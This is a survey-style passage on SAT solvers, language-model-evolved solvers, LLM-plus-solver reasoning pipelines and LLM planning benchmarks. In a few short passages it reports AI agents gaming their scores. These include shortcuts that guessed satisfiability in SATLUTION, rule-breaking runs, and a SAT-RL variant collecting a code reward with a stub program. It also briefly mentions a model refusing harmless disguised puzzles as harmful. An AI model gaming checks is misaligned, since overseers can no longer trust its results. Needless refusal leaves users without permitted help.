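SAT solvers also avoid most of the problems that held back expert systems and Cyc. A solver needs no knowledge of the world, because the formula contains everything relevant. Chip designs already exist in a formal language, so nobody has to interview an expert to obtain them. Researchers can measure progress exactly, and they have shared a standard file format since 1993 and mostly open code since the mid-2000s. People still have to translate each problem into clauses, and a clumsy translation can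 make the formula many times larger. SAT succeeded partly because its researchers left the work of formalizing problems, the hardest part of symbolic AI, to others.

The usual explanation for CDCL's speed is that formulas from industry contain hidden structure that it exploits. Researchers do not yet have a full theory of what that structure is. Solvers can fail even on small formulas that lack it or have the wrong kind.

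One formula that is hard for CDCL solvers encodes the claim that 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20 holes. It has just 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, and the claim is obviously false. But CDCL's learned clauses come from resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs that such formulas are unsatisfiable grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Formulas about whether sums are odd or even can cause similar trouble, although Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Some solvers include special techniques for these cases. Formulas from cryptography are also hard, because a good cipher must be hard to break.

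Random formulas are another difficult case. In random 3-SAT, each clause has three randomly chosen variables, and each variable is negated or not at random. As the number of clauses per variable rises past about 4.27, the formulas change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable, and the hardest ones are near that point.

### AutoSAT and the 2025 competition winner

Solvers are well suited to automatic improvement because speed is easy to measure and a checker catches wrong answers. *AutoSAT*, which first appeared in 2024, gave a language model a simplified CDCL solver and let it rewrite up to nine heuristics, such as the rules for choosing a variable or restarting, but not the human-written main procedure. The result beat MiniSat, an influential solver from the 2000s, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but it beat Kissat, a leading modern solver, on only four. As with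 the planning heuristics that models wrote for Corrêa and colleagues, a bad heuristic would mostly slow the solver down and would not produce false answers.

AE-Kissat-MAB, a solver built on the same idea, came first overall in the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition, where solvers run on a single processor core. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025, *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers*) created it by using three language models to rewrite parts of Kissat, mainly the function that controls restarts. DeepSeek-R1 analysed strategies, GPT-4.5 proposed new ones and Claude 3.7 wrote the code.

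According to the official figures in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321. AE-Kissat-MAB solved more satisfiable formulas than Kissat-public, 173 to 163, but was not among the top three on unsatisfiable ones.

### SATLUTION

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, September 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA Research system in which language model agents change an entire solver. SATLUTION started from the code of five solvers in the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another made it, across hundreds of files. A cluster of 800 computers then ran the new version on the competition's 400 formulas, and the agents used the results to plan the next change. Over 70 cycles, the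 agents added more than 10,000 lines of code.

Because the agents could alter the solver's reasoning itself, each version had to pass two stages of correctness checks before its speed counted. It first had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas. It then ran on a larger set of formulas with known answers, where one program checked every satisfying assignment and a separate DRAT checker checked every proof of unsatisfiability. The system discarded eleven versions that crashed on some formulas, four that failed the checks of answers or proofs, and nine that were much slower than before. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas. This does not prove that the solvers are sound, but users can check each result separately with the proofs the solvers produce.

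The agents also needed rules written by people, such as a ban on guessing an answer without finishing the search. In an early trial without these rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced a much worse solver. Among other things, the agents tried shortcuts that predicted a formula was satisfiable.

Yu and colleagues then tested the evolved solvers on the formulas of the 2025 competition, which had played no part in the process.

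| Solver | Solved in the official competition, of 400 | Solved in the SATLUTION tests, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION solver | did not enter | 347 |
| Second-best SATLUTION solver | did not enter | 345 |
| Third-best SATLUTION solver | did not enter | 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (winner) | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public (runner-up) | 321 | 331 |

The best solver solved 13 more formulas than the competition winner, about twice the winner's official lead over the runner-up. Both competition solvers did better here than in the official results because the hardware was different, but all the solvers in this test ran on the same machines. If the three were picked from dozens of versions for their 2025 scores, some of the margin would be luck.

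Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, which is wrong for AE-Kissat-MAB. The process was also less autonomous than the title suggests. The agents often struggled when left alone, and people fixed wrong answers and memory errors and, in the later stages, directed the overall strategy. The project cost under $20,000, about $1,900 of it for the language models and the rest for computing time.

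Nobody outside the project has replicated the result, and the code is not public. The competition accepts only solvers with published source code, so SATLUTION could not enter without releasing its code.

### Solvers for one kind of formula

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had agents write solvers from scratch, each for one family of formulas. They used 189 families from more than twenty years of competitions. For each family, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was given 80% of the formulas and wrote a solver, which the researchers tested on the other 20%. Writing a solver took about an hour and a half and cost $37 on average.

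Green and colleagues compared each specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on that family's training formulas. They scored each solver by its average solving time, with a double penalty for unsolved formulas. The specialists won on 121 of the 189 families. On average they scored 12 times better, or five times better when the time to check the answers was included.

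The agents worked out what problem each family of formulas described and chose a known method that suited it, rather than inventing new algorithms. One specialist recognised formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsatisfiable by counting more rooks than rows. This is the pigeonhole argument again, which plain CDCL cannot use.

Most specialist solvers stopped quickly on formulas from other families, as they were designed to be able to do. A few also failed on their own families. On one family, a specialist was 917 times better than the general solvers when checking time was excluded, but almost four times worse when it was included, because its proofs were slow to check. Building a specialist is worthwhile mainly for people with many similar formulas. In simulations, it became the best choice for most families once there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve.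 When Green and colleagues put specialists into five real systems, the specialists outperformed the existing tools on new problems in two of them. Some of the other systems used faster methods that the specialists did not support, or skipped proofs.

Green and colleagues built a general solver from over a hundred early specialists, and it won what they call the SAT track of the 2026 competition. The competition ranks solvers separately on satisfiable formulas, on unsatisfiable formulas and overall, so this was probably the satisfiable ranking. The overall winner was satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the news page of a research group in Karlsruhe. Satsuma finds interchangeable parts of a formula, such as the pigeons in a pigeonhole problem, and adds clauses so that the solver does not try every equivalent arrangement. By then, AI-generated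 and AI-tuned solvers competed for their own awards and could not win the regular prizes, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

Agents that work towards a score sometimes raise it without doing the task. To discourage this, Yu and colleagues withheld the competition's scoring formula from their agents until cycle 33. Green and colleagues audited every run, found seven that broke the rules, and reran those seven.

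Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tried to make the score harder to exploit. Their agents wrote 42 scoring functions and ranked designs by a weighted vote that gave little weight to functions that disagreed with most of the others. The agents had to design a physics-inspired program for random 3-SAT formulas guaranteed to have a solution. On formulas with 2,560 variables, the winning design needed a median of 655,000 steps, while a tuned version of the program the search started from had solved fewer than half the formulas after 25 million steps. But a single scoring function fixed in advance by experts produced an even faster design in one run and a much weaker one in another, so the vote mainly made the search more dependable.

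### Language models solving SAT formulas unaided

A language model can also try to solve a formula by reasoning in text, with no solver. SAT is a good test of this because researchers can generate new formulas of any size and difficulty and check every answer exactly. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested models on 960 random 3-SAT formulas at four levels of difficulty, and reasoning models beat ordinary language models at every level. The ordinary models did worse on easy formulas with many clauses than on easy formulas with few, whereas reasoning models wrote extra text to check their solutions.

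Proving that no solution exists is harder for language models than finding one. *SATBench* (2025) turned SAT formulas into word puzzles and asked models whether each had a solution. On the hard puzzles, the models were right on average 67.3% of the time when a solution existed and 39.3% when none did. With equal numbers of each, that would be 53% overall, barely better than chance. The gap suggests that the models tended to answer "yes" when unsure. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and GPT-4o was close to guessing at about 30 clauses.

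These formulas are tiny. *BeyondBench* (2025) uses 4 to 12 variables and at most 4.5 clauses per variable, so its largest formulas have 54 clauses and 4,096 possible assignments. An ordinary program could try every assignment in a fraction of a second.

The formulas that are hardest for solvers may not be hardest for language models. Solvers struggle most with random three-variable clauses when there are about 4.27 clauses per variable, but *SATURN* (2025) argues that this peak hardly shows up in step-by-step reasoning. It instead estimates difficulty for models from the expected number of solutions. A random three-variable clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2<sup>n</sup>(7/8)<sup>m</sup> solutions on average. With 12 variables, that is about 75 solutions for 30 clauses but only about 3 for 54. For two models, the estimate explained about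 70% of the variation in how often they solved a formula within three attempts. *SATURN* and *SATQuest* (2025) also use SAT problems to train models to reason, since a program can score every attempt.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can probably handle larger formulas. They are still unlikely to match solvers by reasoning in text, because a proof that an industrial formula is unsatisfiable can take millions of steps. A model that can run code can instead call Kissat or, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for Green and colleagues, write its own solver.

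## Logic-LM and its successors: the model translates, a solver reasons

Solvers need formulas, but people usually state their problems in sentences. Two systems from 2023, tested on hundreds of problems, used a language model to translate the sentences into formulas, as Lenat and Marcus proposed for Cyc the same year. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) joined language models to four solvers, while *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a single theorem prover.

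### The pipeline

In Logic-LM, the language model receives a problem, a description of a formal language and a few worked examples. It rewrites the problem's facts, rules and question in that language, and a solver computes the answer. Pan and colleagues chose the solver to suit the type of problem. Simple facts and rules went to Pyke, an expert system engine that chains rules forwards, as XCON did, and backwards, as MYCIN did. Statements about "every" or "some" went to Prover9, a prover for first-order logic. A constraint solver handled puzzles about ordering objects, and Z3 handled questions from the American law school admission test.

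If the solver cannot read a formula, it returns an error message. The program sends the model the faulty formula, the message and some examples of common mistakes with their corrections, and asks for a new version. This repeats until the formula runs or the program reaches its limit on attempts. Finally, fixed rules or a language model put the result into words, so that {convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3} becomes "the convertible is the oldest".

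LINC asks the model for ten translations of the same problem, runs Prover9 on each, discards rather than repairs those that Prover9 cannot parse, and returns the most common answer among the rest.

### A puzzle with three houses

In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) gave models a worked example about Arnold, Peter and Eric, who each live in one of three houses in a row. Their lunches are spaghetti, pizza and grilled cheese, and their favourite colours are yellow, white and red.

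The translation creates nine variables, one for each name, lunch and colour. Each variable's value is a house number, counted from the left. The three names must have different values, and so must the three lunches and the three colours. Each clue becomes one constraint.

| Clue | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The people who like red and yellow are neighbours. | \|red − yellow\| = 1 |
| The spaghetti eater likes yellow. | spaghetti = yellow |
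| The pizza eater and the person who likes red are neighbours. | \|pizza − red\| = 1 |
| Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater. | Peter = spaghetti − 1 |
| Eric eats spaghetti. | spaghetti = Eric |

Eric, spaghetti and yellow must share a house, and it can't be house 1 because Peter lives to the left of Eric. Suppose the solver tries house 2. Red must then be in house 1 or house 3. The only neighbour of either house is house 2, so pizza would have to be there, where spaghetti already is. The solver goes back and tries house 3. This puts Peter and red in house 2 and pizza in house 1, and the remaining values follow. Arnold eats pizza in house 1 and likes white, Peter eats grilled cheese in house 2 and likes red, and Eric eats spaghetti in house 3 and likes yellow.

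The three names can go in 3! = 6 different orders, and so can the lunches and the colours, which gives 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 arrangements. With five houses and five features there are (5!)<sup>5</sup>, or about 25 billion. The general formula for H houses and F features is (H!)<sup>F</sup>, because each feature can be ordered independently of the others. He and Wang print it as H! × F, which would give only 600 for the larger puzzle.

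A program that checked a million arrangements a second would need almost seven hours to check all 25 billion. Backtracking rules out most of them without checking each one, but a language model reasoning in text has to write out the same eliminations.

### Results in 2023

This table shows Logic-LM's results with GPT-4, before any repair of faulty formulas. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4 with chain of thought | GPT-4 with Logic-LM | Formulas that ran | Correct answers among those that ran |
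|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (invented facts and rules) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter (simple generated sentences) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 | 87.6 |
| FOLIO (written by experts in natural English) | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

Pan and colleagues report that Logic-LM improved on chain of thought by an average of 10.4% with GPT-4 and 18.4% with the older GPT-3.5. These are relative gains, and the average gain with GPT-4 was about five percentage points. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's advantage grew from 7.1% on questions that needed no chain of reasoning to 39.4% on those that needed up to five steps.

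When a formula failed to run, Logic-LM used the model's chain-of-thought answer instead. This happened on two-thirds of the law school questions, and accuracy on those two-thirds works out to about 35%, the same as GPT-4 achieved without a solver. The whole gain on that test came from the third of questions that GPT-4 translated into formulas that ran.

LINC did best on ProofWriter, where GPT-4 scored 98.3% with it, 26 points more than with chain of thought. On FOLIO, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and reason from them without Prover9. This generally did no better than answering directly, so LINC's gains came from the prover and not from translating the problem into logic.

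### Which problems a solver helps with

He and Wang tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a wider range of problems. The model wrote either Python code that used a constraint or algebra library, or Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the system searches for an answer. It had up to ten attempts to produce code that ran. One test set, ZebraLogic, has 1,000 puzzles like the one above, with two to six houses and two to six features. GSM8K contains school math word problems. GSM-Hard replaces a number in each with a much larger one, and GSM-Reversed gives the answer and asks for one of the original numbers. EntailmentBank asks for a chain of steps from known facts to a conclusion.

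| Test (% correct) | Chain of thought | Python, no worked example | Python, worked example | Prolog, no worked example | Prolog, worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9 | 26.5 | 62.1 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| ZebraLogic, all | 28.2 | 38.1 | 71.7 | 28.9 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 76.2 | 87.8 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.7 | – | 85.8 | – |
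| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | – | – | 27.4 | – |

The rise from 8.9% to 62.1% on hard puzzles depended on the worked example. Without it, GPT-4o tended to write a step-by-step procedure that did some of the reasoning itself and skipped parts of it. With the example, it copied each sentence into the code as a comment and put the matching constraint underneath, which left all the reasoning to the solver. With the same help, CodeLlama-13B, a much smaller model, solved 35.2% of all the puzzles, more than GPT-4o did without a solver.

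The school problems need little search, and much of the knowledge they require is unstated. A reader knows how a word such as "left" or "each" affects the calculation, but a program must include this explicitly. GPT-4o used this knowledge better when it answered on its own than when it wrote code. With large numbers, the code did better because a computer multiplies seven-digit numbers exactly.

EntailmentBank shows the largest loss, but He and Wang tested the solver there only with Prolog and no worked example, the weakest of the four solver set-ups on every other test. A better prompt might have recovered some of the loss, but it would still be awkward to express as rules a statement such as that the carbon dioxide in the air falls when plants absorb it.

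Accuracy with the solvers also fell on larger puzzles. With Python, GPT-4o solved 42.5% of puzzles with five houses and five features, and 12.5% of those with six of each. With Prolog, it solved none that had five houses and four or more features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning in text, also solved none of these. The Prolog programs probably ran out of time, since their accuracy dropped straight to zero and translation errors should lower it more gradually.

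### Newer models on similar puzzles

He and Wang tested no reasoning models, so their scores for models without a solver are out of date. Sun and Meel (2026) report more recent results on related puzzles in *SAT-RL*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 92.0% of the SATBench puzzles in their test, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered 93.0%. Models from 2025 had done little better than chance on the hard puzzles in that set.

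GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.6% on an equal mix of ZebraLogic puzzles, FOLIO questions and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. Their results on the ZebraLogic puzzles alone can't be worked out from these combined scores. But current models are far better at these tasks than GPT-4o was, so a solver adds less when one answer is enough.

In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every combination of conditions under which a message would break a content policy. GPT-5 missed over 99% of the combinations that Z3 could list. The gap is probably this large partly because the lists are long and a model has to write them out item by item.

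### Formulas that run but mean the wrong thing

A translation error carries over into the solver's answer. Suppose a model misreads the fourth clue of the three-house puzzle and puts Peter directly to the right of the spaghetti eater. The constraints still have exactly one solution, with Eric in house 1, Peter in house 2 and Arnold in house 3. This is the mirror image of the right answer, and the solver reports no error. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in Logic-LM, where it confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve.

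Syntax errors are easier to deal with because the solver detects them. In LINC, 38% of the formulas from StarCoder+, a small open model, had such errors, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for GPT-4. Logic-LM also had errors that the solver did not detect. On PrOntoQA, all of GPT-4's formulas ran, yet 16.8% of the answers were wrong. On FOLIO, about a fifth of the formulas that ran led to a wrong answer.

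Logic-LM's repair step did not help with these errors. It raised the share of GPT-4's FOLIO formulas that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. The solver's messages concern only grammar, so they don't show whether a formula matches the text. LINC's vote among ten translations can outweigh an occasional misreading, but not one that the model makes most of the time.

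Many of LINC's errors came from information the translation left out. One problem had the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4 translated both premises but did not add that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book, so Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge. In another problem, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so Prover9 could not infer that the man was German.

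In first-order logic, removing a premise never makes a new conclusion provable. So when information was missing, Prover9 returned "uncertain" rather than a wrong answer. When LINC with GPT-4 answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it identified only 60% of the statements that really were true or false, while chain of thought identified 75%. LINC is preferable where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

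The two methods also failed on mostly different questions. At least one was wrong on 74 FOLIO questions, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those were ambiguous or badly specified. Running both and having a person check the questions where they disagreed would have caught most of the errors.

### Training a model to translate faithfully

Sun and Meel's SAT-RL trains a model to use solvers and rewards it for correct formulas as well as correct answers. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and first trained it on 1,260 problems paired with solver programs. They then used the rewards to train it on SATBench's yes-or-no puzzles. In each attempt, the model wrote solver code, received the output, could revise the code, and then answered.

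A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost slightly more than 1 point, so guessing lost points on average. The model also earned 0.1 points for using the required answer format and 0.1 for code that ran on the specified solver. It earned another point if its formula was logically equivalent to the one SATBench had used to generate the puzzle. Z3 checked this by searching for an assignment that made one formula true and the other false, much as chip designers compare two circuits.

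The trained model answered 97.2% of 525 new puzzles correctly, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. A version of the same model trained to use tools in general, without rewards for solvers or formulas, reached 83.5%. The untrained model scored 14.1%, largely because the scoring program could read fewer than a fifth of its answers.

Sun and Meel also trained a version without the reward for equivalent formulas. Its accuracy was 91.2%, but only 80.6% of its solver calls contained a correct formula, compared with 94.0% for the full method. In some cases it earned the 0.1 reward for working code with a program that only loaded Z3 and printed a message. At least a tenth of this version's answers were therefore right without a correct formula. This is easy on yes-or-no questions, so accuracy on them overstates how well a model translates.

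The training partly carried over to other kinds of puzzles. On Enigmata, a collection of 1,901 varied puzzles, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, though Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5%. The equivalence check applies less widely because it requires a known correct formula. SATBench provides one for every puzzle, but ordinary contracts and instructions don't come with one.

### Choosing a solver

Logic-LM used a solver chosen in advance for each test. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), the language model identifies the type of problem, and the program then sends the problem to Pyke, Prover9, Z3 or MiniZinc, a system for constraint problems. GPT-4o picked the expected solver 98.0% of the time. On a mixture of five tests, it scored 92.1% with the solvers, 75.1% when it had the problem type but answered directly, and 29.0%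 when the program chose solvers at random.

Translation remained the weak point. On FOLIO, GPT-4o scored 69.1% with a solver and 76.0% without one. When Xu and colleagues put three problems into one text, the system got all three right 54.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the best method without a solver. At 92.1% accuracy per problem, it would have got all three right 78% of the time if errors were independent, so having to separate the problems probably caused additional errors.

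Small models mostly failed to write valid formulas. Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.0% with the solvers. After training on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations, it reached 41.0%, still below the 48.7% it had scored by answering directly. Only one of the three small models, a model built for programming, ended up scoring higher with solvers than without them.

On small devices, a program can avoid the problem by not asking the model to translate. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, ran Microsoft's Phi-4-mini on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A small pattern-matching program first replaces each word or symbol in a question with one of 12 classes, so "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. It then uses this sequence to classify the question as arithmetic, algebra, logic or a word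 problem. Ordinary code translates and solves the first three kinds in about 1 to 11 milliseconds, and only word problems go to the model.

This system answered 98.3% of 100 test questions correctly. The best alternative, in which Phi-4-mini wrote a Python program for every question, scored 72.0%. Most of the difference came from the logic questions, where this system scored 100% and the alternative 16%. Phi-4-mini scored 58.7% when it had the same solvers but had to choose and call them itself.

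The overall score of 98.3% required up to 512 tokens for each word problem, which took over two minutes. With a limit of 30 tokens, the model solved only 12% of the word problems and the overall score dropped to 78.0%. The router's large savings in time and energy apply to the 30-token limit. At 512 tokens, the router used about 50% more energy per question than the Python method.

The test also suited the router. Three quarters of the questions had exact solvers, and the four types were easy to tell apart. The logic questions and the word problems each came from their own dataset, and the arithmetic and algebra questions came from different parts of a third. Hand-written rules also sorted them perfectly. The logic program treats any statement it cannot prove as false, so if a fact were lost in translation, the program would wrongly answer "no" where LINC would answer "uncertain".

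### Documents that are only partly formal

Some texts have a clear logical structure but contain terms that nobody can define in logic. Oh and colleagues built Logitext for these. In one of their content policies, a message is disruptive if it addresses a group (C1), the group is defined by a trait such as nationality or race (C2), and the message shows bias (C3), violence (C4) or genocidal intent (C5). No formula captures an "insensitive remark", but the way the conditions combine is simple:

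disruptive = C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (C3 ∨ C4 ∨ C5)

In Logitext, an annotator marks the clauses in the original text and adds this formula. A language model judges whether each clause is true of a message, and Z3 combines the judgements. The system can also produce test messages, for instance ones that are disruptive but involve neither violence nor genocide. For these, Z3 sets C4 and C5 to false, which forces C1, C2 and C3 to be true. The language model drafts a message, checks it against each clause and revises it. If several rounds fail, Z3 finds another combination of truth values, if one exists.

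With Logitext, even the small model GPT-5-nano produced suitable messages almost every time, while GPT-5 on its own did noticeably worse. Results for classifying existing texts were mixed. Logitext beat ordinary prompting on seven of ten tasks drawn from law and general instructions, with 50 to 100 examples each. On one task about companies' supply-chain disclosures, it scored 33% and ordinary prompting scored 72%. An earlier run with 12 examples per task had put Logitext behind on the legal tasks overall, but it won four of those five tasks in the larger run, so the smaller test was unreliable.

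Because a language model judges the clauses, Z3's guarantee covers only the way they combine. A wrong judgement often does no harm inside an "or", because another true clause can still make the whole "or" true, but a single wrong "false" inside an "and" changes the result. In some cases the model misjudged a clause that it had handled correctly when it read the whole document at once. In others the annotation wrongly treated a list of examples in the text as conditions that all had to hold.

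## Planning: language models against classical planners

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Classical planners, such as Fast Downward, do this by searching a formal description of the problem. Planning has become a standard test of how well language models reason without help, because a program can check exactly whether a plan works. Language models did badly on it until late 2024. By 2026 the best of them solved about as many tasks as the best planners, but cost far more to run.

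### One Blocksworld task in PDDL

Most classical planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues published in 1998. It builds on STRIPS, a 1971 planning system by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson. PDDL describes a situation as a list of facts, and any fact not on the list is assumed to be false. Each action has preconditions, which must be on the list before the action can happen, and effects, which add facts to the list or remove them.

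In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. The domain file defines four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The definition of picking up looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
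```

A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. Suppose that in the problem file block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put C on the table | The hand holds C | C is on the table and clear, the hand is empty |
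| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C and clear, the hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B and clear, the hand is empty |

VAL, the usual verifier for PDDL, goes through a plan in the same way. It compares each action's preconditions with the current facts, applies the effects, and finally checks that the goal holds. If a plan starts with "pick up A" while C is on A, VAL finds that "A is clear" is not among the starting facts and rejects the plan at step 1.

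The two halves of this goal interfere with each other. If a program starts by putting A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by putting B on C while C is still on A, it buries A under both. Splitting a goal into subgoals, as the General Problem Solver did, therefore isn't enough.

Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, but planning is PSPACE-complete in general, which makes it at least as hard as SAT and probably harder. One reason is that even the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

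### PlanBench

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built *PlanBench* (2022) to test language models on tasks like this. Its best-known set has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions. The prompts explain the rules, the starting position and the goal in plain English. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reproduces one of them.

The group also made a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which every action and fact has a misleading name, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The logic is the same, and a planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so the change doesn't affect it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-3 solved none of the 600 disguised tasks, and one of 600 when the names were random.

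The next table shows how far models had progressed by September 2024, as reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). Figures are percentages of the 600 tasks, and the models saw no worked example.

| System | Normal names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 |
| o1-preview (a reasoning model) | 97.8 | 52.8 |
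| Fast Downward (a classical planner) | 100 | 100 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is missing because it refused the disguised tasks as harmful. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a glossary that translated the disguised names back, it still solved only about 10% of the tasks. Kambhampati's group concluded that ordinary language models were recalling plans similar to ones in their training data rather than working plans out.

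The o1-preview model weakened this conclusion by solving over half the disguised tasks. But the original test needs very little search, because five blocks can be in only 866 situations. On 110 larger tasks, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions, the model solved only 23.6%. Of 100 tasks with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54. It took 40 seconds and cost about $0.42 per task, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

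### LLM-Modulo: a model proposes and critics check

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models cannot reliably check plans either. They cited experiments on graph colouring, the task of colouring a network's points so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings it had found.

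They proposed leaving the checking to symbolic programs. The name LLM-Modulo alludes to satisfiability modulo theories, in which a SAT solver proposes values and another program checks the arithmetic. The loop works as follows:

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A converter, which may also be a language model, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
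3. Hard critics check correctness. For a PDDL task the critic is VAL, and for a holiday it might be a program that adds up the costs. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may be language models.
4. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into one message and sends it to the model, which writes a new plan.
5. The loop ends when every hard critic approves or the attempts run out.

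If a model proposed "pick up A" in the example, VAL would report that A is not clear, and the model could correct the plan. Like other systems that pair a model with a verifier, the loop is as sound as its critics but not complete, so it may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds and 70% of tasks in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks. VAL's feedback was just as accurate there, but the model seldom proposed anything close to a valid plan.

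*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on travel and scheduling problems, with up to ten rounds per problem. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
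| Routes through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting as many friends as possible | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a free time in several calendars | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The comparison favours the loop, which gave each model up to ten attempts instead of one and used the benchmarks' own marking programs as critics. Such programs don't exist for a real holiday. However, Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo could write critics that were equally good after small corrections. The guarantee covers only what the critics check. In the task of meeting friends, the critic checked that each meeting was possible, but not that the plan included as many friends as it could.

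Kambhampati and colleagues wanted an expert to check the rules of each new domain, which a language model may draft, and the user to fill in whatever the problem statement leaves out. They kept people out of the planning loop because someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right is doing part of the planning. They compared the language model to the knowledge engineer of the expert-system era. The model makes knowledge much easier to collect, but a person still has to confirm that it is correct.

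Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledged that a classical planner needs far less computation for any problem it can handle, but argued that the loop can cover more kinds of problem because critics are easier to combine than planners. One program can check the budget of a trip and another the flight times, so nobody has to build a planner that handles both. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put the stronger o1 models into the same loop and improved their results too.

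Other systems have the language model write the PDDL files and leave the search to a planner. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a coordinating model turns an English request into PDDL, and other models check for contradictions and missing conditions. A planner such as Fast Downward then finds the plan. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) trains the coordinating model for this job, with the aim of matching larger models at a lower cost.

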